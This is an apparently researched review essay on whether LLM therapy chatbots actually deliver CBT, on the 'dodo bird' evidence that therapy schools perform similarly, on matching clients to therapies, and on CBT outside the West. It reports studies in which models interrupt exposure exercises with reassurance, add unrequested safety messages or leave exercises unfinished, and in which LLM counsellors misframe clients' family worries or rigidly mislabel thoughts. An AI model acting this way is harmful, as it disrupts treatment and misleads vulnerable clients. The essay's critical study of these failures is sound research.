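The 19 human transcripts used as the baseline all come from CBT, cognitive therapy or behavioural therapy, and the annotators had all trained in CBT or related therapies. The comparison therefore measures how far the models depart from CBT. Like the models, a good psychodynamic therapist would teach few skills and so differ from this baseline. When the models led, they offered interpretations about four times as often as the human therapists did. Interpretation is a regular part of psychodynamic therapy,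 but it isn't enough to make a session psychodynamic.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to bring the models closer to the therapists. They turned each move into a tool, a function the model has to call before it writes its reply. This reduced the models' average distance from the human rates from 7.8 to 4.2 percentage points, while describing the same moves in the prompt reduced it only to 7.3. The researchers then had the models write four replies to the same turn and counted how often at least one matched the therapist's move. The share rose from 55% to 63% when a therapist's move counted only if most annotators had recognised it, and from 66% to 73% when one annotator was enough.

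These gains of 7 to 9 points suggest that models can make more of a therapist's moves than they normally do. But skill building rose to only 1.9% of turns when the models led. All the researchers work for Sword Health, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and they did not measure whether clients benefit. They say that matching human therapists more closely does not certify a system as competent or safe.

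### Favourite techniques

A CBT therapist needs to choose the technique that suits the moment. Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, tested whether small models can do this if someone lays out the choice for them. For each message from a simulated client, their system separated the trigger, the thoughts, the emotions and the behaviour. The model then drafted one reply for each of three techniques, scored the drafts and sent the best:

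- Validation acknowledges what the client feels.
- Socratic questioning helps the client examine a thought.
- An alternative perspective offers or builds a more balanced thought.

Sinha and colleagues ran 14 cases of ten turns each, so every model chose a technique 140 times. Each model chose the same technique in most turns. Mistral-7B chose validation 90 times and GPT-OSS-20B chose it 115 times, while Gemma 3-12B chose Socratic questioning 109 times. Mistral chose to offer an alternative perspective, the step that completes cognitive restructuring, 14 times, Gemma once and GPT-OSS never. The counts contradict the researchers' conclusion that all the models lean towards validation, because Gemma mostly chose Socratic questioning.

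Lack of knowledge about CBT does not seem to be the reason. The three models correctly answered between 75% and 90% of 220 CBT exam questions. A fourth, DeepSeek-R1-8B, scored 96%, but in a preliminary study its replies were rated least effective, and about two thirds of them were validation.

The study also measures how far the guidance moved each reply, using the formula *F* = *w* × Δ² / (*d* + *ε*). Here *w* is the weight of the chosen technique, and Δ is the difference between the guided and unguided replies in how close they are to the client's message. *d* is the distance between the guided reply and the model's usual replies, and *ε* is a small correction for the wording of the prompt. The models averaged between 1.2% and 1.3%, which the researchers take as a sign that guidance barely affects them.

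That figure is easy to misread as the share of behaviour that changed. The formula squares Δ, which makes small shifts look tiny. With *w* at 1 and the denominator at 0.5, a shift of 0.1 gives 2% and a shift of 0.2 gives 8%. Closeness to the client's wording also doesn't measure how good the CBT is, so the counts of chosen techniques are better evidence.

Those counts don't prove that the models chose wrongly. Eight reviewers, most with a background in psychology or mental health research, said for each turn whether they would keep the chosen reply, and their agreement was close to chance. They preferred another technique in 59% of ratings for Mistral, but kept the model's choice in 58% for Gemma. Still, the choice seems to have varied too little across 14 clients with different problems. The models were also small, and larger ones may choose more flexibly, although the three in *Move by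 Move* had habits too.

### When reassurance interrupts the treatment

Validation and questions are at least part of CBT, but some of an assistant's other habits work directly against a treatment. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, looked for such habits in prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. The client describes a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress until they learn they can bear it. A therapist who soothes the client in the middle of the memory helps them escape the distress, and escape keeps the fear going, as with the woman's unanswered calls.

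Four models wrote the therapist's reply in 250 scenarios from synthetic exposure sessions, and three larger language models judged the replies. In one scenario, a client relives a car crash, frozen and facing oncoming traffic. In the reference reply, a model trained on the protocol only asked the client to rate their distress. Qwen 3.5 told the client they were safe in the room and began a breathing exercise.

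In the 175 scenarios where the client seemed to be getting worse, Qwen scored a perfect 1.00 for acknowledging distress but 0.36 for fidelity to the protocol. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest fidelity score, at 0.57. Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each used the words "you are safe" in between 34% and 42% of their replies. In 49 cases Gemini treated a client's memory as a present emergency. It told one client who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

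The same models did well at ordinary cognitive restructuring. Their overall scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.96 on 146 exercises that asked them to challenge a thought and offer a balanced alternative. When the researchers added a sentence about self-harm to 29 everyday problems, such as housework or sleep, judges flagged safety messages in 31% of Sonnet's results, and GPT-OSS-20B often left the exercise unfinished. Qwen and Gemini responded almost exactly as before.

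Suhas BN and colleagues describe this as one failure that appears in both therapies. Their results fit that description poorly, because Qwen and Gemini failed at exposure but were the steadiest models in CBT. Sonnet may not have failed at all, since many therapists would ask about self-harm if a client mentioned it, even during an exercise about housework.

The study has other weaknesses. No clinician checked the scores. The judges often disagreed about whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate, and one gave an average of 0.52 where another gave 0.90. Only six scenarios involved imminent risk, and for those the paper reports Sonnet's appropriateness as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another. The researchers blame safety training, but they did not compare the same model with and without it, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

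The safety habits are also useful because it is hard for a general assistant to determine whether a person describing oncoming traffic is remembering it or standing in it. Treating a real emergency as an exercise would be far worse than interrupting an exercise. Problems arise when a builder adds a therapy prompt to that assistant and expects the habits to go away.

### If the real framework is a general assistant

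The evidence suggests that many of these systems practise some CBT, mostly where the builder has specified the steps. Models perform well on a two-part restructuring exercise and fairly well in a session where a second model manages the phases. Where the instructions leave a choice open, they tend to ask questions, validate, reassure or advise, as a general assistant would. This tendency may come from the training that makes models agreeable and cautious, though none of these studies tested that directly.

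If a CBT chatbot does not practise CBT, the evidence for CBT does not show that the chatbot works. A developer who cites decades of CBT trials has to show that the chatbot does what the therapists in those trials did. Favourable results from scripted chatbots do not apply to chatbots built on language models either, because clinicians had approved the scripted replies. When a chatbot built on a language model helps people in a new country, CBT may account for only part of the benefit.

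Comparisons between schools become harder to interpret too. Suppose a company offers the woman who turned down the job a choice of CBT, psychodynamic and family therapy, all from the same model with different prompts. If all three mostly tell her that her guilt is understandable and ask how she feels about it, they differ mainly in vocabulary. Developers could check whether the prompts change what the system does by labelling the moves in each version before they recruit any clients.

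Cultural adaptation faces a similar problem. A team might translate the exercises, change the names and rewrite the examples, but leave the assistant's habits unchanged. Those habits reflect cultural assumptions, for instance that a distressed person wants to talk about feelings, or that a crisis line exists and is safe to call. If users dislike the system, the team could wrongly conclude that CBT does not suit them. This is one reason to test both how well CBT suits clients from different cultures and how the underlying models respond to them.

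A system may not have to practise pure CBT to help. If little of a therapy's benefit comes from its particular techniques, a warm assistant that asks good questions might help many people as much as a faithful course of cognitive restructuring.

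## If most therapies work about equally well, does relying on one matter?

An eldest son works on building sites abroad and supports his parents and three younger siblings. His employer has cut his hours, so he now sends less money home. He feels guilty about it, and his chest tightens in the evening before he rings his mother. A doctor has examined his heart and found nothing wrong.

Therapists from different schools would explain his trouble differently. If their treatments would all help him about equally, he loses little by using a chatbot that offers only CBT. There is a good deal of evidence that the treatments work about equally well, at least for the average client.

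### The dodo bird verdict

In 1936 the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig observed that all kinds of psychotherapy seemed to help about equally. He quoted the Dodo in *Alice in Wonderland*, who declares after a race that everybody has won and must have a prize, and psychologists still call the idea the dodo bird verdict. Lester Luborsky and colleagues revived it in 1975 after reviewing trials that compared therapies and finding that most ended in a tie. Bruce Wampold later made the comparison fairer by counting only "bona fide" therapies, which have a clear rationale and are delivered with the intention of helping. *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches* explains that this rule excludes the minimal treatments that researchers sometimes include only as a control.

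Depression has the most evidence. *Psychotherapies for depression* (2021) combined 331 randomised trials with 34,285 patients in a network meta-analysis. This method compares two treatments directly where trials have done so, and otherwise indirectly, using trials that tested each one against the same alternative. CBT, psychodynamic, interpersonal, problem-solving and third-wave therapies did not differ significantly. Only non-directive supportive counselling, in which the therapist mainly listens and encourages, did worse than the rest.

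*Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions, other psychotherapies, pharmacotherapies and combined treatment* pooled 409 trials of CBT for depression. CBT's advantage over other therapies was *g* = 0.06, where *g* is the difference between two groups' average outcomes in standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen CBT client would do better than a randomly chosen client of another therapy about 52% of the time. Against usual care or a waiting list, the advantage was 0.79, or about 71% of the time, but it was 0.45 for self-help CBT without human guidance. The lack of a therapist is therefore probably a bigger concern for someone building an AI therapy system than the choice of school, though the self-help trials may have differed in other ways too.

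*Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders* (Cuijpers, 2026) extends the conclusion beyond depression. CBT has the most trials, but for most disorders there is no evidence that it works better than other therapies. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, warns that treatment guidelines may favour CBT because it has more trials. A builder could still reasonably argue for using CBT alone, since no other therapy does clearly better and each extra school would need its own prompts, training dialogues and safety tests.

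The weaker result for supportive counselling matters for chatbots because listening and encouraging is roughly what a language model does when its instructions don't specify an approach. Supportive counselling still beat usual care by 0.32 standard deviations, and part of the gap between it and other therapies may come from trials that used it as a control, where researchers did not expect it to work. If the rest of the gap is real, a chatbot that claims to deliver CBT but mostly reassures people should be grouped with supportive counselling, the one treatment that did worse than the others.

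### Why different therapies might do equally well

The usual explanation is that most therapies share the ingredients that help clients improve, which psychologists call common factors. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025) describes the best-known version, the contextual model, which has three routes to improvement. First, clients form a real relationship with the therapist. Second, they come to expect improvement because the therapist convincingly explains the problem and offers a treatment that follows from that explanation. Third, they do things that are good for them, such as ringing home again.

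Equal results fit this model but don't prove it. Two therapies might work equally well through different mechanisms, just as two drugs can lower blood pressure by the same amount in different ways. Techniques also seem to have some effect. The same article cites work by Ewbank and colleagues on large sets of online CBT records, in which clients whose sessions spent more time on cognitive and behavioural techniques had higher odds of improving. That is a correlation, and clients who were already doing well may have got through more exercises.

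The contextual model predicts that the choice of school will matter for clients who don't accept the school's explanation of their problem, although people often cite common factors to argue that the choice is unimportant. The model's second route depends on an explanation that the client believes, and clients differ in what they find believable. The eldest son may think his chest is tight because people depend on him and he is letting them down. If a chatbot tells him the tightness comes from how he interprets the situation, he may find this irrelevant or faintly insulting. He would then lose the benefit of expecting the treatment to work. Trials of culturally adapted therapy are one way to test the model's prediction.

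The first route is uncertain for any chatbot. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, points out that much of the value of a therapeutic relationship comes from repairing it after a misunderstanding or disappointment. Nobody has shown that clients can do this with a chatbot. Kabrel also argues that matching a therapist's effect size would not make a chatbot interchangeable with one, because chatbot trials are short and mostly recruit motivated people with mild to moderate problems.

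The dodo bird verdict is also difficult to apply to software because much of the evidence for it comes from human therapists, who can adapt their method. A CBT therapist who noticed the eldest son losing interest could set the thought record aside and ask about his family, and he would still be a CBT client in the trial's data. This flexibility may partly explain why different schools get similar results, and a chatbot with a fixed list of techniques does not have it.

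### Where CBT may have an edge

The evidence that therapies work about equally well is less settled for anxiety, which could be part of the eldest son's problem. *Psychotherapies for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Adults* (Papola, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) compared eight kinds of therapy across 65 trials. Third-wave CBT beat usual care by 0.76 standard deviations, CBT by 0.74 and relaxation therapy by 0.59. Between 3 and 12 months after treatment, only CBT still did significantly better than usual care, and the researchers recommend it as a first choice.

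That does not show that CBT works better than the other therapies. One therapy can reach statistical significance while another narrowly misses it, even though the difference between them could easily be chance. Papola and colleagues compared the therapies with each other at the end of treatment and found no significant differences. A more recent trial, *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, also found none. Average anxiety scores fell by more than half in both groups over 12 weeks.

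Social anxiety used to look like a clear win for CBT. A Japanese guideline, *Clinical practice guideline for social anxiety disorder* (2021), relies on an earlier network meta-analysis in which individual CBT was the only treatment, drugs included, that beat both a waiting list and a placebo. Newer analyses find a smaller gap or none:

- Xiong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative effectiveness of non-pharmacological interventions for social anxiety disorder in adults*, ranked CBT first among the treatments in 104 trials, with an effect of 0.80. A category made up of psychodynamic, interpersonal and similar therapies reached 0.73, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap.
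- Norén, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy for social anxiety disorder*, found a difference of 0.01 between psychodynamic therapy and other active treatments, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.15. That rules out a large difference in either direction but not a small one.
- Simply Psychology's *The Efficacy Of Psychotherapy For Social Anxiety Disorder* summarises a meta-analysis by de Ponti, Matbouriahi and colleagues that found no significant differences between types of therapy. The types it names are CBT, exposure and third-wave therapy, so this is mostly a comparison within one family.

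The best-known challenge to the claim that therapies work equally well across disorders is *Is cognitive-behavioral therapy more effective than other therapies?*, a meta-analysis by Tolin. CBT did better than psychodynamic therapy, but not better than interpersonal or supportive therapy. Its advantage was larger when the researchers favoured CBT, although some of it remained after Tolin adjusted for this. *Comparative clinical trials in psychotherapy* notes that Tolin later corrected a calculation error that had affected the conclusion about anxiety disorders. It also found ten meta-analyses of direct comparisons, five of which reported that one therapy was superior, so the literature is more divided than the dodo bird verdict suggests.

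None of this counts against a CBT chatbot. Where the schools differ, CBT tends to work slightly better, which strengthens the case for relying on it, at least for anxious clients. A better objection to relying on a single school is that average results can hide differences between clients.

### Equal averages can hide unequal clients

In a hypothetical example, clients are split equally between two kinds. With therapy A, 70% of the first kind recover but only 30% of the second. With therapy B, 30% of the first kind recover and 70% of the second.

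| | Everyone gets A | Everyone gets B | Everyone gets the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of clients | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Second half of clients | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| All clients | 50% | 50% | 70% |

A trial comparing A with B would find no difference. A company could cite that trial to justify offering only A, and half of its clients would then recover at less than half the rate they would have with B.

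The benefit depends on how often the matching is right. If a share *p* of clients get the therapy that suits them, the recovery rate is 30 + 40*p* per cent. Guessing gives 50%, a method that is right 60% of the time gives only 54%, and perfect matching gives 70%.

The same figures show how this could become a cultural problem. Suppose researchers test both therapies in a country where 80% of clients are of the first kind. A will help 62% of clients and B only 38%, so A will look much better. If the company then takes A to a country where 80% of clients are of the second kind, A's recovery rate will fall to 38% with no change to the therapy. This would look like a failure to work across cultures, but it would happen because the second country has fewer of the clients A suits best.

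Real response rates are lower than those in the example. Cuijpers (2024), in *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies*, reports that 38% of patients with panic disorder responded to therapy, as did 36% of those with generalised anxiety and 32% of those with social anxiety. These rates leave room for better matching, but some people may not respond to any available therapy. Researchers would also likely have noticed a reversal as large as the one in the table if they had measured the characteristic behind it. Real reversals are therefore probably smaller, or depend on something that trials rarely record, such as whether the client believes the therapy's explanation.

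### How well matching works in practice

Researchers have tried to match clients to therapies either by predicting what will help them or by asking what they want. Matching has produced modest benefits.

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 951 patients in English services. For some patients, an algorithm used their characteristics to recommend starting with either guided self-help or more intensive therapy. The others followed the usual route, in which most people begin with self-help and move up if it fails. Reliable and clinically significant improvement occurred in 52.3% of the algorithm group and 45.1% of the others, a worthwhile difference. But the algorithm mainly recommended how much therapy people should receive, so the trial provides little evidence about choosing between schools of therapy.

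Predicting who will improve is easier than predicting which therapy will help them more. *Does baseline severity interact with the effects of psychotherapy for depression?* (2026) found, in its main analyses of 387 trials, that therapy had larger effects in trials whose patients were more severely depressed at the start. This helps in deciding who should get therapy, but not in choosing between CBT and family therapy for the eldest son, because severity might raise the benefit of both.

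Asking clients what they want is simpler. *The Impact of Accommodating Client Preference in Psychotherapy* (Swift, Callahan and colleagues, 2018) combined 53 studies. Clients who got what they preferred had outcomes about 0.28 standard deviations better, and those who did not had nearly 1.8 times the odds of dropping out. The effect on outcomes is several times CBT's 0.06 advantage over other therapies for depression. But the studies also covered preferences about the therapist and about what happens in sessions, so not all of the effect comes from preferences about the school of therapy.

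*Psychotherapies for depression* concludes that preference and availability may matter more than type when people choose a therapy. It adds that describing patients in more detail might one day allow them to be matched more closely to a therapy. Cuijpers (2026) counts personalised treatment among the promising developments but expects only small, incremental gains from any of them.

These findings put a rough limit on the harm of offering only one school. The 20-point loss in the constructed example is probably far too high for a typical group of clients. A small average loss could still include a large loss for a minority of clients, and a system that offers only CBT can do little for a client who prefers another approach. Adding schools would solve this only if the system or the client could choose well among them.

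### One client, four explanations

What would a good match look like for the eldest son? Each school would form its own case formulation from the same facts.

A CBT therapist would probably find two loops. In one, he thinks he is failing his family, puts off the call because it feels unbearable, and then feels worse for avoiding it. In the other, he notices the tightness, takes it for a heart problem despite what the doctor said, and tenses further. The therapist would ask what his mother said when the last payment was smaller, and what happens to his chest if he stays on the phone. This could help within weeks if his family is less disappointed than he fears. It could also overlook the real problem if they are now short of money and he is right to worry.

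A psychodynamic therapist would be interested in guilt that seems larger than the shortfall. The man has been responsible for his siblings since he was a boy, and nobody asked whether he wanted to leave. He may be angry about that and find guilt easier to admit. The therapist might ask what it was like to be the eldest, or what he stops himself from telling his mother. This could uncover a problem that a pay rise would not fix. But the therapist might also wrongly assume that he is resentful, and treat an ordinary duty as a symptom.

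A systemic therapist would focus on the weekly call. His mother never asks about money, he never mentions his hours, and his sister knows about both but keeps quiet. They are all protecting one another, so the only news they exchange is the size of the payment. The therapist would ask who at home would worry first if he told them, and might suggest telling his sister before his parents. The risk is that by being open he could lose his standing as the provider. This approach also does little to help with his tight chest when he is alone at night.

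An acceptance-based therapist would help him practise noticing the tightness as a sensation, without arguing with the guilt or looking for its origins. He would then consider what kind of son and brother he wants to be this month with the money he has. He might ring home on time and help his youngest brother revise for an exam. This approach suits a situation he can't change soon, but if he could contest the pay cut, learning to live with it would be the wrong lesson. Being asked what matters to him may also puzzle him if he sees his duties as given rather than as values he has chosen.

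All four conversations could go well, but they would produce different information, because each therapist learns mainly about what they ask. After ten exchanges, the CBT therapist has a list of thoughts and the systemic therapist knows about the sister. Each has some support for the formulation they started with. With a chatbot limited to CBT, the sister might never come up, and then anyone who later read the transcript to check whether CBT had been the right choice wouldn't learn about her either.

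### When the distressing thought is true

Suppose the eldest son also writes that his foreman cut his hours because he is foreign. A CBT chatbot could easily treat this as jumping to conclusions and ask him for other explanations. If the foreman cut only the foreign workers' hours, the exercise trains him to doubt a correct conclusion. It may also delay a complaint that could get his wages back.

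Debt can be an even clearer example. Say he owes 6,000 to the agent who found him the job, at 3% interest a month. The first month's interest is 180 and he can pay only 150, so he then owes 6,030. The thought that he will never clear the debt at this rate sounds like a catastrophic prediction, but it is correct. He needs different terms, or advice on whether the loan is legal.

A competent CBT therapist who finds that the client's thought is accurate will turn to solving the problem. *Psychotherapies for depression* offers some support for this approach, since problem-solving therapy had somewhat better long-term results than some of the alternatives. A chatbot is more likely to treat an accurate thought as distorted if it learned from synthetic dialogues in which every client has a distorted thought. It also can't see the work rota or the loan agreement, so it has to ask about them.

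Agreeing with everything he writes would be no safer. He may be wrong about the foreman, and he could lose his job if he makes an angry accusation. Either way, the chatbot needs to find out what happened before it decides whether his thinking is the problem. Therapists from the other three schools need to do this too, since a therapist can interpret, reframe or accept a real injustice just as easily as dispute it.

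### What practitioners found

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. The study uses the same peer counsellors' work on CBT prompts and the same 27 simulated sessions as the group's earlier comparison, so the two studies are not independent. The researchers followed the prompt-writing for 18 months, across models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They sorted the problems that the counsellors and psychologists reported into 15 kinds of ethical violation, using professional codes such as the American Psychological Association's.

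The first on their list is rigid adherence to a method. In several sessions the model labelled quite different thoughts as the same distortion, black-and-white thinking. One psychologist complained of "generic and rote definitions pulled from self-help books". A model can use CBT's vocabulary in every session without using its methods well, so this is compatible with evidence that models often fail to practise CBT.

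Another simulated client, who resembled the eldest son, came from the Global South and had broken some of the family's rules. The client was sad because their mother had found out and was hurt. The model replied that the client's worth did not depend on what somebody else did or said. In a similar case, a peer counsellor observed that the model kept turning the user's worry about their role in the family into an issue of independence and personal boundaries.

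The practitioners also reported that models erred in both directions when judging whether a client's distress was justified. One model told a peer counsellor that their own actions were contributing to their mental health problems. The researchers call this gaslighting, which seems too strong for a single remark that a behavioural therapist might make with good reason. In another session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born, and the model sympathised. All the psychologists thought it should have challenged her. They may well have been right, but they had only a transcript and, like the model, couldn't know what her father wished.

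The study is good evidence that these failures occur, but weaker evidence about their causes. Iftikhar and colleagues do not report how often each failure happened. They tested only CBT prompts, so it is unclear whether a psychodynamic or family therapy prompt would have produced fewer or different failures. Several of the 15 violations, such as abandoning a client who mentions self-harm, have little to do with any school of therapy. The psychologists all had experience in CBT and lived in one country, and the models are now old. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call for studies of other therapies and of fine-tuned models.

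### One blind spot, millions of clients

A therapist who practises only CBT has blind spots too. Software is arguably worse because it can repeat a mistake in far more conversations than any human therapist could have. Iftikhar and colleagues mention a Character.AI persona called THERAPIST that claims training in CBT and has held more than 40.1 million conversations.

If a chatbot repeats the same failures, a second attempt is also less likely to help. Suppose each therapist fails with 10% of clients, independently of the others. A client who tries two therapists then has a 1% chance of not being helped by either. If a chatbot always fails with the same 10%, trying it again doesn't help them, and neither does switching to another app that runs on the same model with a similar prompt. Out of a million clients, 10,000 would be left without help after trying two therapists, compared with 100,000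 after trying the chatbot twice. Both succeed with 90% of clients on the first attempt, so an ordinary trial would not detect the difference.

Human therapists are not that independent of one another. They often share textbooks, training and a culture, and many follow guidelines that favour CBT. In the group's earlier study, Iftikhar and colleagues reported sessions in which both the human counsellors and the model missed signs of depression that the psychologists noticed. The true figure for human therapists therefore lies between 10,000 and 100,000. Still, therapists differ in age, faith, family history and training, and clients can use those differences to find someone who understands them.

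Defenders of a single method can reply that a uniform system, even one with a known weakness, is safer than a varied profession because its faults are easier to find and fix. A company can run the eldest son's messages through its chatbot a thousand times, count how often it disputes the debt, and change the system for everyone in a day. Nobody can test and correct 10,000 private practices this way, so most of their weaknesses remain unknown, and a therapist may repeat the same mistake for 30 years without anyone noticing.

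The reply is partly right, but it depends on someone looking for the fault. Tests with simulated clients who all have distorted thoughts will not reveal it, nor will an average recovery rate of 50%. The peer counsellors' experience also suggests that the fault can be hard to correct. They were trained in CBT and spent 18 months revising their prompts, yet the 15 problems persisted across models and prompting strategies. Better models or fine-tuning might succeed where prompts did not, but a correction that suits the eldest son would reach every other client on the same day. Some of those clients' guilt does come from a distorted thought, so the company would have to test the correction on them as well.

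## Does cognitive behavioural therapy work outside the West?

Most tests of CBT outside the West have used human therapists or lay counsellors. These trials are the best evidence on whether the method itself works there, because poor results from a chatbot might only reflect a fault in the software. If CBT did not help people in Lahore or Harare when a person delivered it, a chatbot teaching the same exercises would be unlikely to help them.

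### Explanatory models and "thinking too much"

Arthur Kleinman, an American psychiatrist and anthropologist, developed the idea of explanatory models in the 1970s. In his view, the patient and the doctor each bring their own account of an illness to a consultation, and the two may differ on what caused it and what should help. *Explanatory models of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression among Afghan refugees* describes the open questions he devised to bring out the patient's account. Clinicians still use versions of these questions, asking, for example, what the patient thinks caused the problem and why it started when it did. According to *An Explanatory Framework for Understanding Mental Health Needs of Afghan Refugees*, a mismatch between the two accounts often discourages people from ethnic minorities from seeking or staying in treatment.

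Kleinman also warned against what he called the category fallacy, which is to take a diagnosis developed in one culture, find people elsewhere with the same symptoms, and conclude that the diagnosis means the same thing there. The anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere illustrated the problem by applying a South Asian diagnosis to Americans. In parts of South Asia, weight loss, sexual dreams and discoloured urine can together be diagnosed as a disease of semen loss. A researcher could easily find American men with all three symptoms, but that would not show that Americans suffer from semen loss. Matching symptoms are therefore weak evidence that people understand their trouble as the diagnosis describes it, though this doesn't imply that depression is unreal outside the West.

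*Kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much", is a well-documented idiom of distress among Shona speakers in Zimbabwe. They also use the word to explain distress, since they regard too much thinking as a cause of anxiety, low mood and bodily complaints such as a painful heart. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists it among its cultural concepts of distress.

The Shona idiom *kufungisisa*, like CBT, links distress to thoughts, but it refers to thoughts that won't stop, whereas cognitive restructuring is meant for inaccurate thoughts. A client who believes that thinking has made her ill may not want to consider the same thought from both sides. She might prefer help turning her worries into a decision, which is roughly what Zimbabwe's best-known therapy programme offers.

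### Does CBT assume an independent self?

Critics argue that CBT assumes a particular kind of person. In 1991 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama contrasted an independent self, which people define by their own traits and wishes, with an interdependent self, which they define by their relationships and roles. CBT seems designed for the independent self, because the client examines private thoughts, judges them for herself, sets personal goals and often practises assertiveness, or stating her wishes plainly. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) points out that Chinese has no term for "assertiveness". If the woman who turned down the job told her parents what she wanted, a CBT therapist might record progress even though she and her family felt that something had gone wrong.

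Judith Beck, who heads a leading CBT training institute, holds, however, that CBT's theory does not dictate the client's goals, and she treats asking about a client's values as part of ordinary CBT. On this view, the same woman could use CBT to test whether her parents have really given up on her, or to plan a refusal that shows respect.

*Culturally sensitive psychotherapy* argues more broadly that people's own beliefs about illness fit well within general Western models. Its main example is the biopsychosocial model, which explains illness through the interaction of bodily, psychological and social factors. But a model this broad can accommodate almost any belief, so the fit gives little indication of whether a thought exercise will help someone who holds that belief.

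Practitioners tend to take a middle position. *A qualitative study to explore views of patients* reports on 45 interviews about CBT for psychosis in China. Nearly all the professionals interviewed stressed cultural and spiritual values, and some said CBT was usable once adapted. However, the researchers had chosen their themes in advance, and the need for adaptation was one of them.

If CBT depends on an independent self, as the critique claims, it should help less in places where people mostly see themselves through their families and roles, and trials can test whether it does.

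### Depression trials outside the West

The largest comparison found that therapy for depression had a larger effect in non-Western trials than in Western ones. Tong, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychotherapy for adult depression in low- and middle-income countries*, pooled 405 trials, 105 of them from outside North America, Europe and Australia. Therapy outperformed the control condition by 1.10 standard deviations in the non-Western trials and by 0.57 in the Western ones. Just over half of the non-Western comparisons tested CBT.

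The way researchers ran the trials probably explains much of why therapy appears nearly twice as effective outside the West in these figures. The effect was 0.69 in non-Western trials with a low risk of bias and 1.93 in those with a high risk. A standard correction for missing unfavourable studies lowered the overall non-Western figure to 0.60. Usual care may also amount to very little in a country with few mental health services, which would make a therapy compared with it look more effective.

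Income may matter more than culture. Effects were largest in the poorest countries, and Tong and colleagues found no significant difference between rich Western and rich non-Western countries. If therapy were much less effective for people who define themselves through their relationships, its effects should have been at least somewhat smaller in rich Asian countries than in rich Western ones.

Effects also varied very widely between trials. From this variation, Tong and colleagues calculated that a new non-Western trial could plausibly find anything from a harm of 0.80 to a benefit of 3.00. The results are good evidence against the claim that therapy in general, and CBT in particular, fails outside the West. But they can't show that it suits every non-Western group, and they exclude fully self-guided treatment, the kind most like using a chatbot alone.

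Research on ethnic minorities within Western countries supports the same conclusion, though it started late. According to *Culturally Responsive Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy*, a 1988 review covering the previous 20 years found only three outcome studies of CBT for anxiety in minority groups, two of which had just two participants each. *Culturally Responsive Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Ethnically Diverse Populations*, a 2023 review, concludes that CBT is effective for ethnic minorities, with a non-significant trend towards weaker effects than for White clients.

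### Trials of culturally adapted CBT

In many of these trials, researchers changed the therapy to suit the clients, which raises the question of how much the changes helped. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis of such trials, covers 16 randomised ones in which the researchers described their CBT as culturally adapted. Negative numbers in the table mean fewer symptoms than in the control group.

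| Outcome | Trials | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10 | −0.86 | −1.66 to −0.07 |
| Depression | 14 | −0.59 | −1.23 to 0.04 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 8 | −0.66 | −1.94 to 0.61 |
| Bodily symptoms | 3 | −0.89 | −1.61 to −0.16 |

Only the results for anxiety and bodily symptoms are statistically significant, yet Wakif and colleagues describe the effects on anxiety and depression as the strongest and most consistent. Their figures for depression do not support that description. The depression effect shrank to −0.34 after they adjusted for possibly missing studies.

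The anxiety results also varied widely between trials, and about 96% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The true effects had an average of −0.86 and a standard deviation of 1.22. If they follow a bell curve, adapted CBT would have no benefit, or do harm, in about a quarter of settings. Ten trials are too few to estimate that proportion precisely, but the average is clearly a poor guide to the effect in any one setting.

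The meta-analysis gives a total of 4,787 participants, which seems to count many people several times, once for each outcome. Its depression analysis includes 14 of the 16 trials but only 1,582 people, and the numbers analysed for each outcome add up to 4,751, close to the stated total. Another 21 trials met the criteria but reported their statistics too poorly to use.

Nine of the study's 16 trials took place in the United States, Britain or Germany, with groups such as Cambodian refugees, Latino adults and British South Asian mothers. These clients may face the same mismatch with CBT as people in Phnom Penh or Lahore, but they live among Western institutions, and those who join a trial may be more used to them.

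The meta-analysis can't show whether adapted CBT is better than standard CBT. In 12 of the 16 trials, the control group received usual care or a place on a waiting list. A positive result in such a trial could come from the adaptation, the CBT itself, or regular meetings with a therapist. Only one trial, with Chinese Americans in California, gave the control group standard CBT. The meta-analysis also excluded self-help, apps and every other digital format.

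### Comparing adapted and unadapted therapy

A fair test of adapted therapy compares it with the original in similar groups, but few researchers have run one. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring* notes that only a handful of studies, including the Californian trial, found adapted CBT more effective than standard CBT.

Three meta-analyses test more directly whether adaptation helps. Benish, Quintana and Wampold (2011) compared adapted therapy with credible, unadapted therapies. Hall and colleagues reviewed 78 studies covering 13,998 people, and separately analysed the nine that compared an adapted treatment with its own unadapted version. In *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups*, Arundell, Barnett and colleagues (2021) analysed 30 trials in which the control group received some active treatment. In the table, a positive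 difference favours adaptation.

| Meta-analysis | What adapted therapy was compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Benish and colleagues | A credible therapy without adaptation | 0.32 |
| Hall and colleagues | The same treatment without adaptation | 0.52 |
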